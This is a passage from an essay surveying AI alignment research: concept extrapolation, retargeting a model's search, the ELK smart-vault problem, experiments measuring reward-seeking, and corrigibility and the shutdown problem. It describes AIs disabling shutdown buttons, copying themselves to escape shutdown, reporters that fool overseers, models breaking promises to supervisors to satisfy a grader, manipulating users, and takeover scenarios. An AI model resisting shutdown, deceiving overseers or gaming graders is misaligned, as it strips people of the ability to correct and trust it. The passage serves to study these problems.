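One reader thought that the problem was much smaller for language models, which learn their concepts largely by working out what people mean. Such a model has learned what people mean by "vampire", although vampires don't exist. This answers the jewellery example well, since a model trained on chemistry textbooks already distinguishes diamond from glass. But its concept of diamond is about as precise as the textbooks, and the problem arises when the model learns things that no textbook covers. The same reader argued that scientists now overturn basic concepts less and less often. Another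 replied that physicists were also very satisfied with their theories in the late nineteenth century, just before relativity and quantum mechanics.

Stuart Armstrong calls this problem model splintering. In a 2022 interview on the podcast AXRP, *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, he gives the example of the ether, which physicists thought carried light until they abandoned the idea. His proposed solution is concept extrapolation. *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023) describes this as the ability to extend a concept or goal defined in one context to others. An AI with this ability would notice that a concept had split, and would then need a rule for acting on several versions of it.

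### Acting on several readings at once

Lonsdaleite is a rare form of carbon in which every atom has four carbon neighbours, as in diamond, but the atoms form a hexagonal crystal instead of a cubic one. By Yudkowsky's definition it is diamond, although mineralogists usually list it separately. Suppose an AI has three readings of its goal. "Bonded" counts any carbon atom with four carbon neighbours, "cubic" counts only the cubic crystal, and "hard" counts any carbon crystal that scratches sapphire. It is considering three plans:

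| Plan | Cubic crystal, tonnes | Lonsdaleite, tonnes | Bonded | Cubic | Hard | Lowest score | Sum of logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 8 | 9 | 1 | 9 | 1 | 4.39 |
| B | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4.83 |
| C | 4 | 4 | 8 | 4 | 8 | 4 | 5.55 |

A commenter on Jose's post suggested maximin, which picks the plan whose lowest score is highest, in this case Plan B. Another suggested adding the logarithms of the scores, which ranks plans in the same order as multiplying the scores. The products are 81 for Plan A, 125 for Plan B and 256 for Plan C, so this method picks Plan C. Logarithms grow more and more slowly, so a very high score on one reading can't easily make up for a very low score on another. If Plan A produced three more tonnes of lonsdaleite, its plain total would be 25, against 20 for Plan C, but its product would be 144, so adding logarithms would still pick Plan C.

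The commenter who proposed logarithms pointed out that maximin often leaves an AI indifferent between plans. If Plan B also produced four tonnes of lonsdaleite, with nothing else changed, its scores under "bonded" and "hard" would rise from 5 to 9, but its lowest score would still be 5. Maximin would therefore rate the two versions of Plan B equally, while the logarithmic rule would rate the new one higher.

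Maximin also depends on the units. If the "cubic" reading were measured in hundreds of kilograms, its scores would be 10, 50 and 40, the lowest scores would be 9, 5 and 8, and maximin would pick Plan A. Changing the units doesn't affect the ranking by logarithms, because it adds the same amount to every plan's total. But a reading on which only indivisible carbon atoms count would give every plan a score of zero. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so the AI could no longer use logarithms to rank the plans. Under maximin, it would be indifferent between them.

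Armstrong (2019), in *When Goodharting is optimal*, works out when it is safe to mix several candidate goals. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim for it. Two conditions are that the candidates have comparable scales and that the mixture reflects any diminishing returns in the real goal. Suppose a robot has 100 turns to divide between two places, and thinks there is a 51% chance that its goal is to be in the left one and a 49% chance that it is to be in the right one. It should spend all 100 turns on the left if every turn is worth the same, but 51 on the left and 49 on the right if the value grows with the logarithm of the time spent.

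Armstrong thinks the most important condition, and the hardest to ensure, is that the right goal is among the candidates and doesn't get an unfairly low probability. If the AI in the example had never thought of "cubic", its remaining scores would be 9 and 9 for Plan A, 5 and 5 for Plan B, and 8 and 8 for Plan C. Both rules would pick Plan A, which yields one tonne of what people wanted. Jose's problem threatens this condition. When people retarget the model, it may not yet have the concepts it needs to tell the readings apart, in which case it can't include them all. It would have to redo the list each time a concept split.

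The commenter who proposed logarithms doubted that either rule would be practical, because each new yes-or-no question about what counts as diamond doubles the number of readings. Twenty questions give about a million readings, and 300 give about 2 × 10⁹⁰, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Another commenter replied that planners already deal with exponentially many plans. That reply isn't fully convincing, because a planner can ignore most plans and still find a good one, whereas maximin depends on the single worst reading. If one reading in a million gives a plan a disastrous score, a random sample of a thousand readings will miss it 99.9% of the time.

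Maximin is easy to apply to diamonds, however, if the readings differ only in whether they count some extra material. The strictest reading then always gives the lowest score, so maximin amounts to making as much as possible of the plainest kind of diamond, and nobody has to list the other readings. This shortcut fails if the readings conflict, for example if one favours diamonds near the AI and another favours diamonds anywhere.

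### Whether a diamond-seeking AI would keep its concept

Turner (2022), in *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem*, argues that an AI could keep a stable concept of diamond without any such rule. He proposes ordinary training instead of retargeting. The AI first learns about the world by predicting data and imitating people. Its developers then reward it for approaching diamonds and penalise it for approaching chairs, sapphires or other shiny objects. It then learns harder and harder tasks, such as chess and mazes, with a diamond at the end of each. Turner wants an AI that makes a great many diamonds, and thinks a pure diamond maximiser is a very unnatural thing to aim for.

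Turner gives two reasons to expect the AI's concept of diamond to last. First, the AI's decisions already depend on that concept, so each reward reinforces it, and a stranger concept that could do the same job has little chance to replace it. Second, once the AI understands its own training, it will try to keep the concept, because losing it would lead to fewer diamonds. He thinks nobody has to define diamond exactly, since the AI will steer towards typical diamonds like the ones in its training.

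One commenter suspected that the AI would steadily move towards stranger and more effective concepts, and that only its own wish to keep its concept of a diamond might hold this back. Another thought Turner's claim sounded too good to be true, and expected early learning to have less influence on later concepts in very large networks. Turner lists sudden changes in the AI's concepts as an open question. His example is an AI that thinks it is a robot and then discovers that it is running on a server farm. It may still know what a diamond is, but it is no longer clear what it means for a diamond to be near it.

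Soares replied in *Contra shard theory in the context of the diamond maximizer* (2022). Shard theory is Turner's view that an agent's values consist of many learned influences, or shards, each active in certain situations. Soares argues that when the AI reflects on itself, conflicts between its shards could go either way. For example, some people who couldn't bring themselves to kill a hundred thousand people one by one could drop a nuclear bomb. On reflection, such a person might decide to care more about distant people, or less about those nearby. Soares expects the AI to end up valuing a mixture of things that went along with diamonds in training, and to fill the universe with something that isn't diamond.

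Turner answered that an AI which mostly cares about diamonds would reject such a plan because it wouldn't lead to diamonds. This is a good argument if the AI can recognise the change as a loss, but it is much weaker if the concept splits into two, because the AI judges the plan with the concept it has. An AI that has never distinguished lonsdaleite from diamond will see nothing wrong with a plan to make only lonsdaleite. Once it learns the difference, both materials fit its old concept, so it can't decide which one to make just by trying to keep that concept.

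Another commenter expected the AI to develop many shards, each with a slightly different idea of what a diamond is. Its preferences might then lean towards cut and polished stones, because the people giving the rewards think of diamonds that way. Wentworth doubted that this variety would give much protection, since whatever makes one imperfect version fail will probably make many others fail too. In the example with three plans, "bonded" and "hard" are both wrong about lonsdaleite, and adding more readings that share this mistake would make the sum of logarithms worse.

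## What the user wants, and imitation of humans

In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, Wentworth guesses that user intention and human mimicry would be easier targets than human values. This is probably because a language model has to work out what people want in almost every conversation, while it may never need to distinguish lonsdaleite from diamond. He gives no argument for the guess, but the way developers train language models provides one.

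Developers first train a model to predict the next word across a vast collection of text. Suppose a hotel guest in the text asks the clerk for a pharmacy. The clerk names one that closes in ten minutes, and the guest's reply begins "No, I meant". To predict the rest, the model has to work out what the guest wanted, perhaps from an earlier remark about a feverish child. Books and chat logs are full of such corrections, so the model gets constant feedback on its guesses about what people intend. A person's values are harder to check against text, because they show up in choices spread over many years, and people often disagree about what their own values imply. Imitating humans is even easier to learn than what the user wants, because predicting what a person would write is the training task itself.

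### Choosing a goal from what a model already knows

Seth Herd (2024), an alignment researcher, sees retargeting as one of a family of methods. In *Goals selected from learned knowledge*, he contrasts them with reinforcement learning, where developers try to create a goal by rewarding the right behaviour. Herd would instead let the system learn about the world by any method, then select one of its learned concepts as its goal. He expects learning from prediction to produce richer concepts than learning from reward, because a reward is a single number, whereas a wrong prediction gives the system a separate correction for every part it got wrong.

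Another method in the family, proposed by the researcher Steve Byrnes, applies to agents with a critic, a component that judges how good a situation is, much as the dopamine system does in the brain. The developers would get the agent to think about doing whatever they tell it and use interpretability tools to check that it was thinking about that. They would then strengthen the connections from the neurons active at that moment to the critic. Herd says that a person who went through this would wake up loving the idea of following the developers' instructions.

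Herd compares this to teaching an alien about kindness by reading its mind, waiting until it thinks about kindness and saying "that!" A commenter pointed out that experiments that steer models through their internal concepts usually succeed only about 70% of the time on unfamiliar behaviours. Herd agreed that nobody can do this safely yet, but thought developers could try several times on AIs below human level.

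He finds "Do what I mean, and check with me" the most attractive target, which he considers simpler than human values and so easier for an AI to learn and for people to identify. He wouldn't trust language models to understand human flourishing in every context, but he thinks they understand well enough what it means to let a particular team shut them down.

In *Instruction-following AGI is easier and more likely than value aligned AGI*, Herd compares the ideal AGI (artificial general intelligence, an AI that can do most of what people can) to a good employee. If the boss wants higher sales of one product, the employee won't get them by ruining the sales of another. The employee also won't clear the boss's calendar without asking, even if sure that the boss secretly wants a holiday. People don't have to solve ethics before they start using such an AI, and they can correct it as they find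 out what they want.

One reader objected that this only seems to avoid the problem of values. To do what people mean, not just what they say, an AI has to know what their values imply about each instruction, so a perfect instruction-follower would act as if it had those values itself. That may be true of a perfect one, but most instructions need much less. If "tidy the garage" has a thousand sensible readings, ten yes-or-no answers are enough to pick one, and the AI can ask for some of them. Settling every choice that a person's values bear on would take more questions than anyone could ask.

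### Wishes that usually agree

"What the user wants" can refer to several concepts, which nearly always agree. For example, a user might type "Book me the cheapest flight to Lisbon on Friday" and also hope to arrive in time for dinner.

| Concept | Flight it selects |
|---|---|
| What the user asked for | €60, with an 11-hour stopover |
| What the user meant | €95, direct, landing at 5 p.m. |
| What the user would approve | €140, direct, under a banner that falsely claims a 50% discount |
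| What the user would say if asked | €75, landing at midnight, because this user always says that price matters more than time |

On many days, the cheapest flight is also direct and honestly advertised, so it is the right choice under all four concepts. Bookings from those days don't help people find one of these concepts inside a network. If what users meant and what they would approve differ in one booking in 2,000, a thousand random bookings have a 61% chance of containing no case that separates the two. People can construct such cases on purpose, as they can build a maze with blue doors, but only if they can tell which flight the user meant.

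### The smart vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) considers what happens when people can't tell whether an AI has done what they want. In its example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault full of cameras. One part of the AI, the predictor, forecasts what the cameras will show after each possible sequence of actions, and the AI picks a sequence whose forecast looks good to people. If a thief would take the diamond and put a photograph of it in front of the camera, the forecast would still look perfect, even though the predictor had to model the thief and the photograph to make it.

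The owners would like to train another component, the reporter, to read the predictor's internal state and tell them whether the diamond is still there. They train it on cases where they think they know the answer. A reporter can do well on these cases as a *direct translator*, which reports what the predictor has worked out about the diamond, or as a *human simulator*, which reports what a person watching the cameras would believe. *Prizes for ELK proposals*, an announcement of a contest on this problem, explains that the human simulator translates only the observations into the human's model of the world, then fills in everything else as a human would.

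As with the mannequin that people labelled as human, more examples of the same kind don't help. Suppose people label 10,000 cases and thieves fool them in 20. The human simulator matches all 10,000 labels, but the direct translator matches only 9,980, so training favours the human simulator. The Alignment Research Center, where Christiano and his co-authors published the report, doubts that giving the labellers more time or AI assistants would be enough either.

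Someone who retargets a search runs the same risk. "The user's wish is fulfilled" and "the user would say that it is" match in every case that people can verify, as do "good" and "looks good". Wentworth's guess is therefore plausible as a claim that the model has the concept of user intention, but much less plausible as a claim that people can identify it.

The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* includes an idea for telling the two reporters apart. It uses pairs of worlds with identical camera images, one where the diamond is safe and one where a hacker has made it look safe. A human simulator must give the same answers in both, so the trainers could reward reporters whose answers differ between the two. But a dishonest reporter could earn the same reward by basing its answers on an irrelevant fact that the cameras miss, such as the humidity in the vault.

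The general problem is still open, but researchers can now detect some things that a model represents but doesn't mention. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites a monitor that reads the activations of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. In about 5% of sampled training episodes, the monitor found signs that the model was aware of being graded, even where the model never said so. Such tools may work best on easy cases. Researchers who built 56 models with hidden behaviours found that tools that helped on easier models often made results worse on models with more robust adversarial training.

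According to *Core assumptions of ELK*, the vault problem is solvable only because the diamond is a natural concept for both the people and the predictor. User intention also poses a difficulty that the diamond doesn't, because even an honest reporter may have no settled fact to report. The diamond is either in the vault or not, but a user who has never thought about stopovers may have no preference until the assistant asks, and the wording of the question may affect the answer.

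Small errors may not matter much if the AI only has to avoid gross violations. *Giving AIs safe motivations* argues that sabotage, escape and attacks on people would flagrantly violate most reasonable instructions. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* adds that safe instruction-following tolerates more error than a long-term goal that an AI optimises extremely hard. Both are good points about an assistant that treats its instructions as limits, but they are weaker for retargeting if the new target drives the whole search. A strong search for "the user would say that the wish is fulfilled" could turn up photographs of diamonds instead of real ones.

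### Present wishes and later ones

In *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (2018), Christiano counts an AI as aligned if it is trying to do what its operator wants. If the operator prefers oranges but the AI goes out to buy apples because it believes the operator likes them, Christiano still calls it aligned, since it is only mistaken about what the operator wants. Philosophers call this the *de dicto* reading, on which the goal is whatever fits the description "what the operator wants". On the *de re* reading, the goal is the particular thing the operator wants, in this case oranges, so the AI buying apples isn't pursuing it.

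People who retarget a search face a similar choice. They can copy the current value of the model's variable for what the user wants, or they can make the search read that variable every time it plans. With a copy, the AI would keep buying apples after the operator complained, whereas it would switch to oranges if the search read the variable each time.

A live reference also gives the AI a reason to ask the user. Suppose the AI is 80% sure the user wants apples, the right fruit is worth 10 and the wrong one nothing, and a question annoys the user enough to subtract 1. Buying apples straight away is worth 8 on average, and asking first is worth 9. If the AI is 95% sure, buying apples straight away is worth 9.5, so it shouldn't ask.

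The drawback of a live reference is that the AI can fulfil a wish by changing it. Suppose a user wants tickets to a sold-out concert, and the AI has a 40% chance of finding some and a 95% chance of talking the user into an evening at home. If its search scores plans by whether they fulfil the user's later wish, the AI will choose persuasion. It will look for tickets if the search uses a copy of the present wish, but it will keep looking after the user has sincerely lost interest.

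Herd raised a version of this problem in 2025, in *Problems with instruction-following as an alignment target*. Developers currently train models to carry out the last instruction they received. If a capable AI's top priority is to fetch someone a coffee, it has a reason to stop anyone from cancelling the order, because it won't fetch the coffee if its goal changes. Herd's best fix is to make the AI care most about following the *next* instruction, but this gives it a reason to resist shutdown, since it couldn't follow any more instructions after that. He therefore suggests ranking three goals, with shutting down when told to first, staying open to new instructions second, and carrying out the last instruction third. He admits that this feels like "a clumsy hack", but thinks developers might well try it, since language models already handle ranked goals fairly well.

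An AI that does what its user wants also has to recognise the people in charge, detect impostors, and know what to do if the person it answers to dies or a group gives conflicting orders. Herd thinks that emphasising obedience in training would make a model more likely to follow people who try to jailbreak it, which means tricking it into ignoring its restrictions. Even the rightful users may want foolish or malicious things, and this becomes more dangerous as more people control powerful AIs. One commenter argued that an AI has to weigh the harm its user's requests would do to others, so it needs a good grasp of human values. Herd still considered instruction-following an easier target than human values, but harder than he had first thought.

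### The user and the grader

Herd's remaining problem is that developers train models for several things at once, including following instructions and solving hard problems. An automatic grader often scores the solutions, so training encourages a model to learn what the grader rewards as well as what the user wants. If the model merged the two into one concept, nobody could point its search at only what the user wants.

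Højmark and colleagues, who work at OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, tested how models respond when these wishes conflict. They call a model *reward-seeking* to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. To instil beliefs about the grader's preferences, they trained copies of a model on thousands of invented articles, memos and textbooks. If they had stated the preferences in the prompt, a capable model might have recognised the test and changed its behaviour.

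In one copy's documents, the grader rewards list comprehensions, a compact way to build a list in the programming language Python, while users prefer the longer for-loops. In the other copy's documents, the preferences are reversed. The documents never show an AI acting on these preferences, so the model can't just imitate an example. The researchers then gave both copies ordinary programming tasks and measured R, the share of answers that used comprehensions. The grader's pull is

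R(grader prefers comprehensions, users prefer loops) − R(grader prefers loops, users prefer comprehensions)

A model that merged the grader and the users would represent the same mixture of preferences in both sets of documents, so the difference would be about zero. A model that followed the users instead would give a negative difference.

The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, applies this method to four snapshots from one training run of OpenAI's o3 model that included no safety training. The researchers used three pairs of coding habits and four parties: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership, and an invented European law as a control. They retrained 36 copies of each snapshot. Averaged over 14 sets of tasks, the grader's influence relative to every other party grew from the early snapshots to the late ones, while the differences between the other parties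 changed comparatively little.

Another experiment tested honesty. Some documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task by any means and a leadership that demands honesty, and others described the reverse. The model then had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool that it needed for its task. The late snapshot broke the promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards finishing, and 9% if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For the early snapshot, the figures were 40% and 24%. Learning that the grader rewards finishing rather than honesty therefore multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 early in training and about 68 late in training.

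Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, supplied two models that had learned to cheat on coding tests. The grader's average pull on the choice between comprehensions and loops was 33 percentage points in the original gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, and 86 in the cheating version. In Kimi K2.5, it rose from 2 to 15. Against users alone, the pull rose from 29 to 83 in gpt-oss-120b and from 0 to 7 in Kimi K2.5.

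The large gaps are good evidence that these models distinguish the grader's wishes from other people's, but weaker evidence that they have the concept a retargeter needs. The "users" in the documents are the worldwide community of programmers who work with AI assistants, and they share a taste in code. "User intention" usually means one person's half-expressed wishes in one conversation, which the experiment doesn't involve.

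To validate the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b to please the grader, the leadership or the user. On short Python tasks, the measurements identified the right party each time. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers attribute this to its training, since the original model already favoured the grader and learned to please the user less well than the other two parties. This is slight evidence that training a model to aim at what the user wants may be harder than expected.

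The experiment measures behaviour, so it can't show where the network represents either concept. A reader of the researchers' forum summary, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, quoted a related result from Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Simple probes detected awareness of the grader, but sparse autoencoders didn't, possibly because it is a complex concept made up of others. User intention may well be just as hard to isolate. Højmark and colleagues expect models to represent the user, the grader and the developer more sharply as they become more capable. But the researchers warn that much more reinforcement learning could reshape a model's concepts into ones that ordinary documents can't describe.

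### Imitating a person

An AI that imitates a person doesn't have to decide which of the person's wishes to serve. In another 2022 post, Wentworth called imitating humans the best of the "Dumb Alignment Ideas". A model would predict what alignment researchers will write, so people could read the researchers' solution in advance. The result should be no worse than what the researchers would have achieved, and it might arrive sooner.

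Wentworth distinguishes simulating researchers from predicting what they would write. Ideally, people would run detailed copies of researchers' minds for a long time in a stable environment. In practice, they would ask a language model for something like a Wentworth essay from 2050. If the model generalises too little, it will repeat what he has already written. If it generalises very well, it may infer that a superhuman AI will have taken over by 2050, and write what that AI would write under Wentworth's name. Such an essay would presumably be written to bring the takeover about. Asking for an essay from the near future is safer but less useful.

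Researchers could try to edit the model so that it assumes a world without a takeover. Wentworth measures the size of this assumption in bits. If the model thinks humanity has a 1 in 32 chance of avoiding a takeover, the assumption takes 5 bits, and in most of the worlds that fit it, the researchers probably succeeded. If the chance is one in a million, the assumption takes 20 bits, and strange events such as an asteroid strike become plausible reasons for the lack of a takeover. If an asteroid had a 1 in 2 million chance of ending AI research, it would account for one in 62,500 of the worlds without a takeover in the first case and half of them in the second. Worlds hit by the asteroid would produce few essays on alignment. Wentworth concludes that mimicry can help only if people are already fairly close to succeeding.

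A commenter replied that asking a model about an unlikely world isn't always dangerous. Any particular sequence of rainy and sunny days is improbable, but a model can easily simulate it. People could even specify weather that affects turnout in key districts, so that politicians who favour strict AI regulation win. The commenter admitted that the model might then infer that a powerful AI may be controlling the weather. Another commenter suggested simulating a researcher who wakes up on the same day over and over, with notes on all the previous work but no memory of it, so that the model never has to predict the distant future.

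Retargeting a planner at "write what this person would write" adds a difficulty if the person reads the results. The planner could match the person's writing more closely by making the person more predictable, for example by encouraging them to write the same essay every month. To rule this out, the target has to be what the person would have written without the AI's influence. Nobody can observe that, so it is much harder to check than the person's actual words.

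A participant in the discussion *Just Imitate Humans?* worried about the human shortcomings an imitation would share, and most of all that people may not be safe in extreme or unusual circumstances. Someone trustworthy in an ordinary job might not be if they could think a thousand times faster than everyone around them, and no record of their past behaviour would show a model, or its makers, what they would do.

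## Corrigibility: accepting correction as the goal

People will probably make mistakes when they choose a goal for an AI, whether that goal is diamonds, the user's wishes or human values. Corrigibility is an unusual target because its purpose is to let them fix those mistakes. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) defines an AI as corrigible if it cooperates with its creators when they try to correct it. Such an AI lets people change it or switch it off, and preferably helps them. It doesn't deceive or manipulate its programmers. It repairs broken safety measures, or at least reports them, and it keeps itself and any systems it builds open to correction.

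To point a search at corrigibility, people would have to find it among the model's concepts. That will be much easier if one idea lies behind all corrigible behaviours than if only alignment researchers would group them together.

### The shutdown problem

Soares and colleagues study the simplest kind of correction, in which the AI should stop when people press a button. This is difficult because an AI usually achieves more of its goal if it keeps running.

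Suppose a robot is painting a house. It values a finished house at 10, and there is a 40% chance that the owners will press its shutdown button first because they dislike the colour. The robot could cut the button's wire before it starts, which would waste paint worth 1. It could also paint over the windows, which would waste paint worth 2 and make the owners 90% likely to press the button. The designers give the robot c points if it shuts down when the owners press. The table shows the robot's expected score for each option:

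| Points for shutting down (c) | Just paint | Cut the wire | Paint over the windows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 9 | 0.8 |
| 10 | 10 | 9 | 9.8 |
| 20 | 14 | 9 | 18.8 |

If c is too low, the robot disables the button, and if c is too high, it provokes the owners into pressing it. It paints without doing either only if c is between 7.5 and 10.4. The right value can also change. If c is 10 and the robot discovers that the house is a mansion worth 20, it cuts the wire, because that scores 19 and just painting scores 16.

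Stuart Armstrong's remedy, utility indifference, keeps adjusting the points for shutting down so that they always equal what the robot would expect to achieve if nobody pressed the button. The score of an action a is then

E[ U_N | button not pressed, a ]

where U_N is the robot's normal goal. For the small house, the three options now score 10, 9 and 8, and for the mansion 20, 19 and 18, so the robot just paints in both cases.

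But the robot now ignores what happens after a shutdown, because its adjusted score counts only the case where nobody presses the button. Suppose it writes software for a paint sprayer, and making the sprayer obey the shutdown button would lower the robot's score by 0.01. The robot won't do it, however much damage an unstoppable sprayer might cause.

The robot also plans as if nobody will press the button. Soares and colleagues give the example of an agent that gets 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If the agent just watches, it expects 5. If it builds a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails, an unpressed button guarantees heads, so it expects 10. An agent that can't reach its own button might commit to a destructive act after a bad outcome, so that people would press the button.

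Penalizing the agent for deception or for blocking the button doesn't remove its reason to do these things, so it would look for methods the penalties don't cover. Soares and colleagues compare this to trying to fix a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element.

Another idea is to make the AI unsure what people want, so that it treats a press of the stop button as evidence that stopping is probably better. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), this works only if the AI's uncertainty is well calibrated and people press the button for sensible reasons. If the AI can get the same information another way, it may prefer to disable the button, get it that way, and decide for itself.

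### Which behaviours belong to the concept

These failures show how hard it is to write corrigibility as a formula, but they don't rule out a trained model having the concept. A model can learn what a dog is, and nobody has a formula for that either. Wentworth, who had once doubted that corrigibility was a coherent idea, reread the old results in 2022 and found them unimpressive. He wrote that people had tried a few hacks that didn't work.

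It is less clear what the concept should include. The philosopher Elliott Thornley asks only that an agent shut down when someone presses a shutdown button, and that it neither prevent nor cause the button press. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) replaces the button with any kind of shutdown request, requires shutdown only in certain circumstances, and drops the ban on causing requests. An AI that is about to cause a catastrophe may do well to encourage people to stop it, but Thornley's rule forbids this.

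Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, keeps the list and gives the agent separately learned safety goals. Nayebi proves that if the agent learns each goal with a small error, the chance of breaking any safety criterion stays bounded. This guarantee is useful for training an agent from scratch, but someone retargeting an existing model would have to find every item on the list.

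At 20 bits per concept and 2 per "and", the four behaviours that Soares and colleagues describe would take 86 bits to specify, even if the model had a single concept for each. The extra bits matter less than the risk that the list is incomplete, because a planner could satisfy all four and still obstruct correction in a way nobody listed. A single concept of accepting correction might cover that case too.

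### The case for a simple core

Yudkowsky has suggested that an AI might get the concept of corrigibility from building another AI. A builder that knows it makes mistakes has to consider how it would want the new AI to behave when something goes wrong. Any mind that builds agents faces this problem, so many minds might arrive at the same answer. One reader found this circular, because an AI might prefer to give its creations its own values and so have no use for corrigibility.

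Christiano, who proposed a different version of the idea, expects that training won't have to get corrigibility exactly right. An AI that is mostly corrigible wants people to find its remaining flaws, including flaws in its corrigibility, so each round of correction should make it more corrigible. He calls this a broad basin of attraction, like a bowl in which a ball rolls to the bottom from any starting point. If an AI has 100 flaws and helps people fix 70% of those that remain in each round, fewer than three are left after three rounds. But this assumes that every flaw is equally easy to find, and the AI won't volunteer the flaw that matters most, one that makes it conceal things.

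*The Veto Variable* reports that no result has yet settled whether training leads to Christiano's basin or to AIs that protect their goals. Wentworth and his collaborator David Lorell think Christiano's corrigibility and Yudkowsky's are related but different concepts, and that Christiano's gives much weaker guarantees of safety. If so, even if a model had both concepts, people would still have to tell them apart.

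Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, makes the strongest claim for a single concept in a series of essays that begins with *0. CAST* (2024), short for "corrigibility as singular target". Harms describes a corrigible agent as one that sees itself as a flawed tool and focuses on empowering its principals, the people it answers to, to fix its flaws. He thinks obedience, caution, openness and willingness to shut down all follow from this.

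He also thinks corrigibility should be the AI's only ultimate goal. An AI that also wants to cure diseases has a reason to resist anyone who tries to stop it, which may outweigh its corrigibility. An AI that wants only to be corrigible can still work on cures, but only because its principals asked. Some readers of the series complained that it relied too much on recognising corrigible behaviour when one sees it. *Simplifying Corrigibility* instead tries to reduce the concept to a bare minimum.

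Wentworth and Lorell share the complaint about lists, which they call "scattered wishlists". In *Corrigibility = Tool-ness?* (2024), they try to derive corrigibility from the idea of a tool. People make plans with gaps. Someone can decide to hang paintings in a flat and work out later how to attach them to the wall. A tool fills many similar gaps without disturbing the rest of the plan, so a screwdriver that sprays flames out of its back is a bad tool. A good tool also lets its user notice and correct mistakes, as a drill does when the user can feel the resistance suddenly increase.

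They checked the idea against a longer list of properties that another researcher had proposed. Lack of side effects, openness to correction and a focus on the present task seemed to fit. They rejected others, such as explanations from a separate translator system, because a screwdriver is corrigible without one. The concept excludes some properties, which is some evidence that it has definite content. But they don't settle which patterns in the world people agree to call a "side effect", and without an answer nobody can test whether a model draws the same boundaries. A reader also pointed out that being a tool differs from being corrigible, since some tools may be hard to correct and a corrigible AI may have to do sweeping things with many side effects.

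A later attempt, *Instrumental Goals Are A Different And Friendlier Kind Of Thing* (2025), starts from instrumental goals, which serve other goals. Someone whose only goal is to bake a cake won't mind if the oven melts afterwards. A restaurant chef who bakes the same cake for the business will protect the oven, put the eggs back where colleagues can find them, and leave counter space free, because nobody knows what the next customer will order. Wentworth and Lorell suggest building an AI that has only instrumental goals, like the chef's. It would avoid interfering with most other people's plans and keep its own actions easy to follow.

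Harms objected that the chefs cooperate because they all want the restaurant to succeed. He predicted that an agent with no such shared purpose would turn the universe into batteries, computers and robots, which are useful for almost any goal. Wentworth answered that this would interfere with most other plans, so the constraints would forbid it. Harms later agreed that there would be some hope if one natural set of constraints protects goals in general. Nobody has yet shown that such a set exists.

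### Why it may run against the grain

Yudkowsky thinks corrigibility is "anti-natural" for a capable planner. *Consequentialism & corrigibility* takes him to mean that powerful AIs will care only about future states of the world. Such an AI ranks plans by their outcomes, so it would treat a person reaching for the off switch as an obstacle, like a locked door or a missing part, and use the same planning skill to get past all three. To accept shutdown, it would need an exception for one kind of obstacle, and that exception would become harder to maintain as its planning improved.

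The essay replies that people have preferences that aren't about future states, such as being able to turn off an AI whenever they want. It sketches an AI that judges each plan both by how many paperclips it produces and by how well it fits the concept "the humans will remain in control". This shows that a goal-directed AI can value human control, but the concept then has to hold up when the AI searches hard for plans that fit it. If the AI persuades people never to want to press a working off button, they remain in control only in one sense.

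Yudkowsky and Soares explain their reasons more fully in material that accompanies their 2025 book on superintelligence. *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* reproduces parts of that material, and the person who posted it had not seen anyone really respond to the arguments.

The two camps disagree less than they seem to, because a concept can be easy to understand but hard to follow, as a vow of silence is. Retargeting is supposed to set what the search pursues, so step 1 depends mainly on whether the model has the concept. Yudkowsky's worry applies once the AI starts planning, and it is more serious if the AI keeps other ultimate goals that correction would frustrate. That is a good reason to follow Harms's advice about a single target.

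Harms has since decided that parts of his proposal need serious revision. One flaw is that his formal measure of the principals' power can reward an AI for ruining things they might have wanted but didn't ask for. In simplified form, the measure compares how good the outcome is by their values when they act on those values with how good it would be if they had acted on some other set. Suppose a principal is equally likely to prefer tea, coffee or juice and asks for tea. The AI's score is the tea drinker's satisfaction minus the average satisfaction of all three possible principals. If serving tea gives the tea drinker a satisfaction of 1 and the other two 0, the AI scores 1 − 1/3, or about 0.67. If the AI also ruins all the coffee and juice in the world, and the other two would rate that at −10 each, the score rises to 1 − (1 − 10 − 10)/3, or about 7.33.

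Harms also came to doubt that an almost corrigible AI can always improve in small steps. Perhaps every neural network can come close to perfect corrigibility but none can reach it, so the next improvement would need a different kind of system. Neither this doubt nor the fault in the formula shows that the informal concept is incoherent. But the fault clearly shows that an exact definition can seem to capture corrigibility until an optimiser works on it.

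### Itself, its principals and its future changes

A planner can aim at diamonds without a concept of itself, but to aim at corrigibility it needs concepts of the AI that people may correct, the people entitled to correct it, and changes that haven't happened yet. The maze mouse had none of these concepts. Language models are trained on a lot of text about AI developers and retraining, but a model also has to recognise that it is the AI that people may correct.

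In a corrigibility goal, "itself" could mean the program that is running now, the trained network, or every copy and helper the AI has started. If it means only the running program, the AI can start a copy on another computer and then accept shutdown. "Principals" could mean the developer, the customer or whoever has the password, including a thief. The AI may also have to revise these concepts as it learns, like Turner's imagined robot that discovers it is running on a server farm. "Manipulation" is value-laden, because where people draw the line between persuasion and manipulation depends on what they care about.

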